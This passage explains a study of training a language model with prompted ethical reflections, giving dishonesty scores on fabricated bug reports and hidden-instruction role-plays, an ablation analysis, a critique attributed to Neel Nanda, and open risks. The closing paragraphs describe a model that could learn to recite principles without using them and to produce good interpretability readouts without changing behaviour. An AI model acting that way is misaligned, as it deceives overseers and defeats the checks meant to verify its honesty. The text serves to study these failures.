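| Average dishonesty | Original model | After training | Original, ablated | After training, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
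| Role-plays with hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the bug reports, the ablation removed most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The evidence from the role-plays is weaker. The ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10, so much of its effect may be unrelated to the training. With the words ablated, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower without the ablation, so about three-quarters of the benefit seems to depend on something other than those words. The researchers mention ethical concepts missing from their list and changes that the lens can't detect.

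In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda calls the technique very cool but doesn't consider it much evidence for the paper's main claims, since various theories of how language models think could have suggested it. For example, training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest in general. That would also improve its behaviour when nobody asks for a reflection, and it is compatible with the ablation result if the model represents honesty along the ablated directions. A more specific test would train another copy on the same reflections as separate documents, unconnected to the tasks. If that copy improved as much, the improvement would not depend on the interrupted tasks.

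The researchers don't yet know how widely the technique generalises, or whether it can teach anything more specific than considering ethics in a certain kind of situation. Heavy training could also break the link between the model's reflections and its reasoning during the task, because the training checks only the reflections the model gives when prompted. At first, the easiest way to improve those reflections may be to consider the principles during the task. With enough training, though, a model could learn to recite the principles when prompted without using them in its work.

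The J-lens might not reveal that a model had only learned to recite, because it detects what a model is disposed to say, and such a model would still be disposed to say "honest". Developers who use this training would therefore need to keep measuring behaviour on tasks that never ask for a reflection. They should also avoid training the model to produce good J-lens readouts, which could improve the readouts without changing what the model does.
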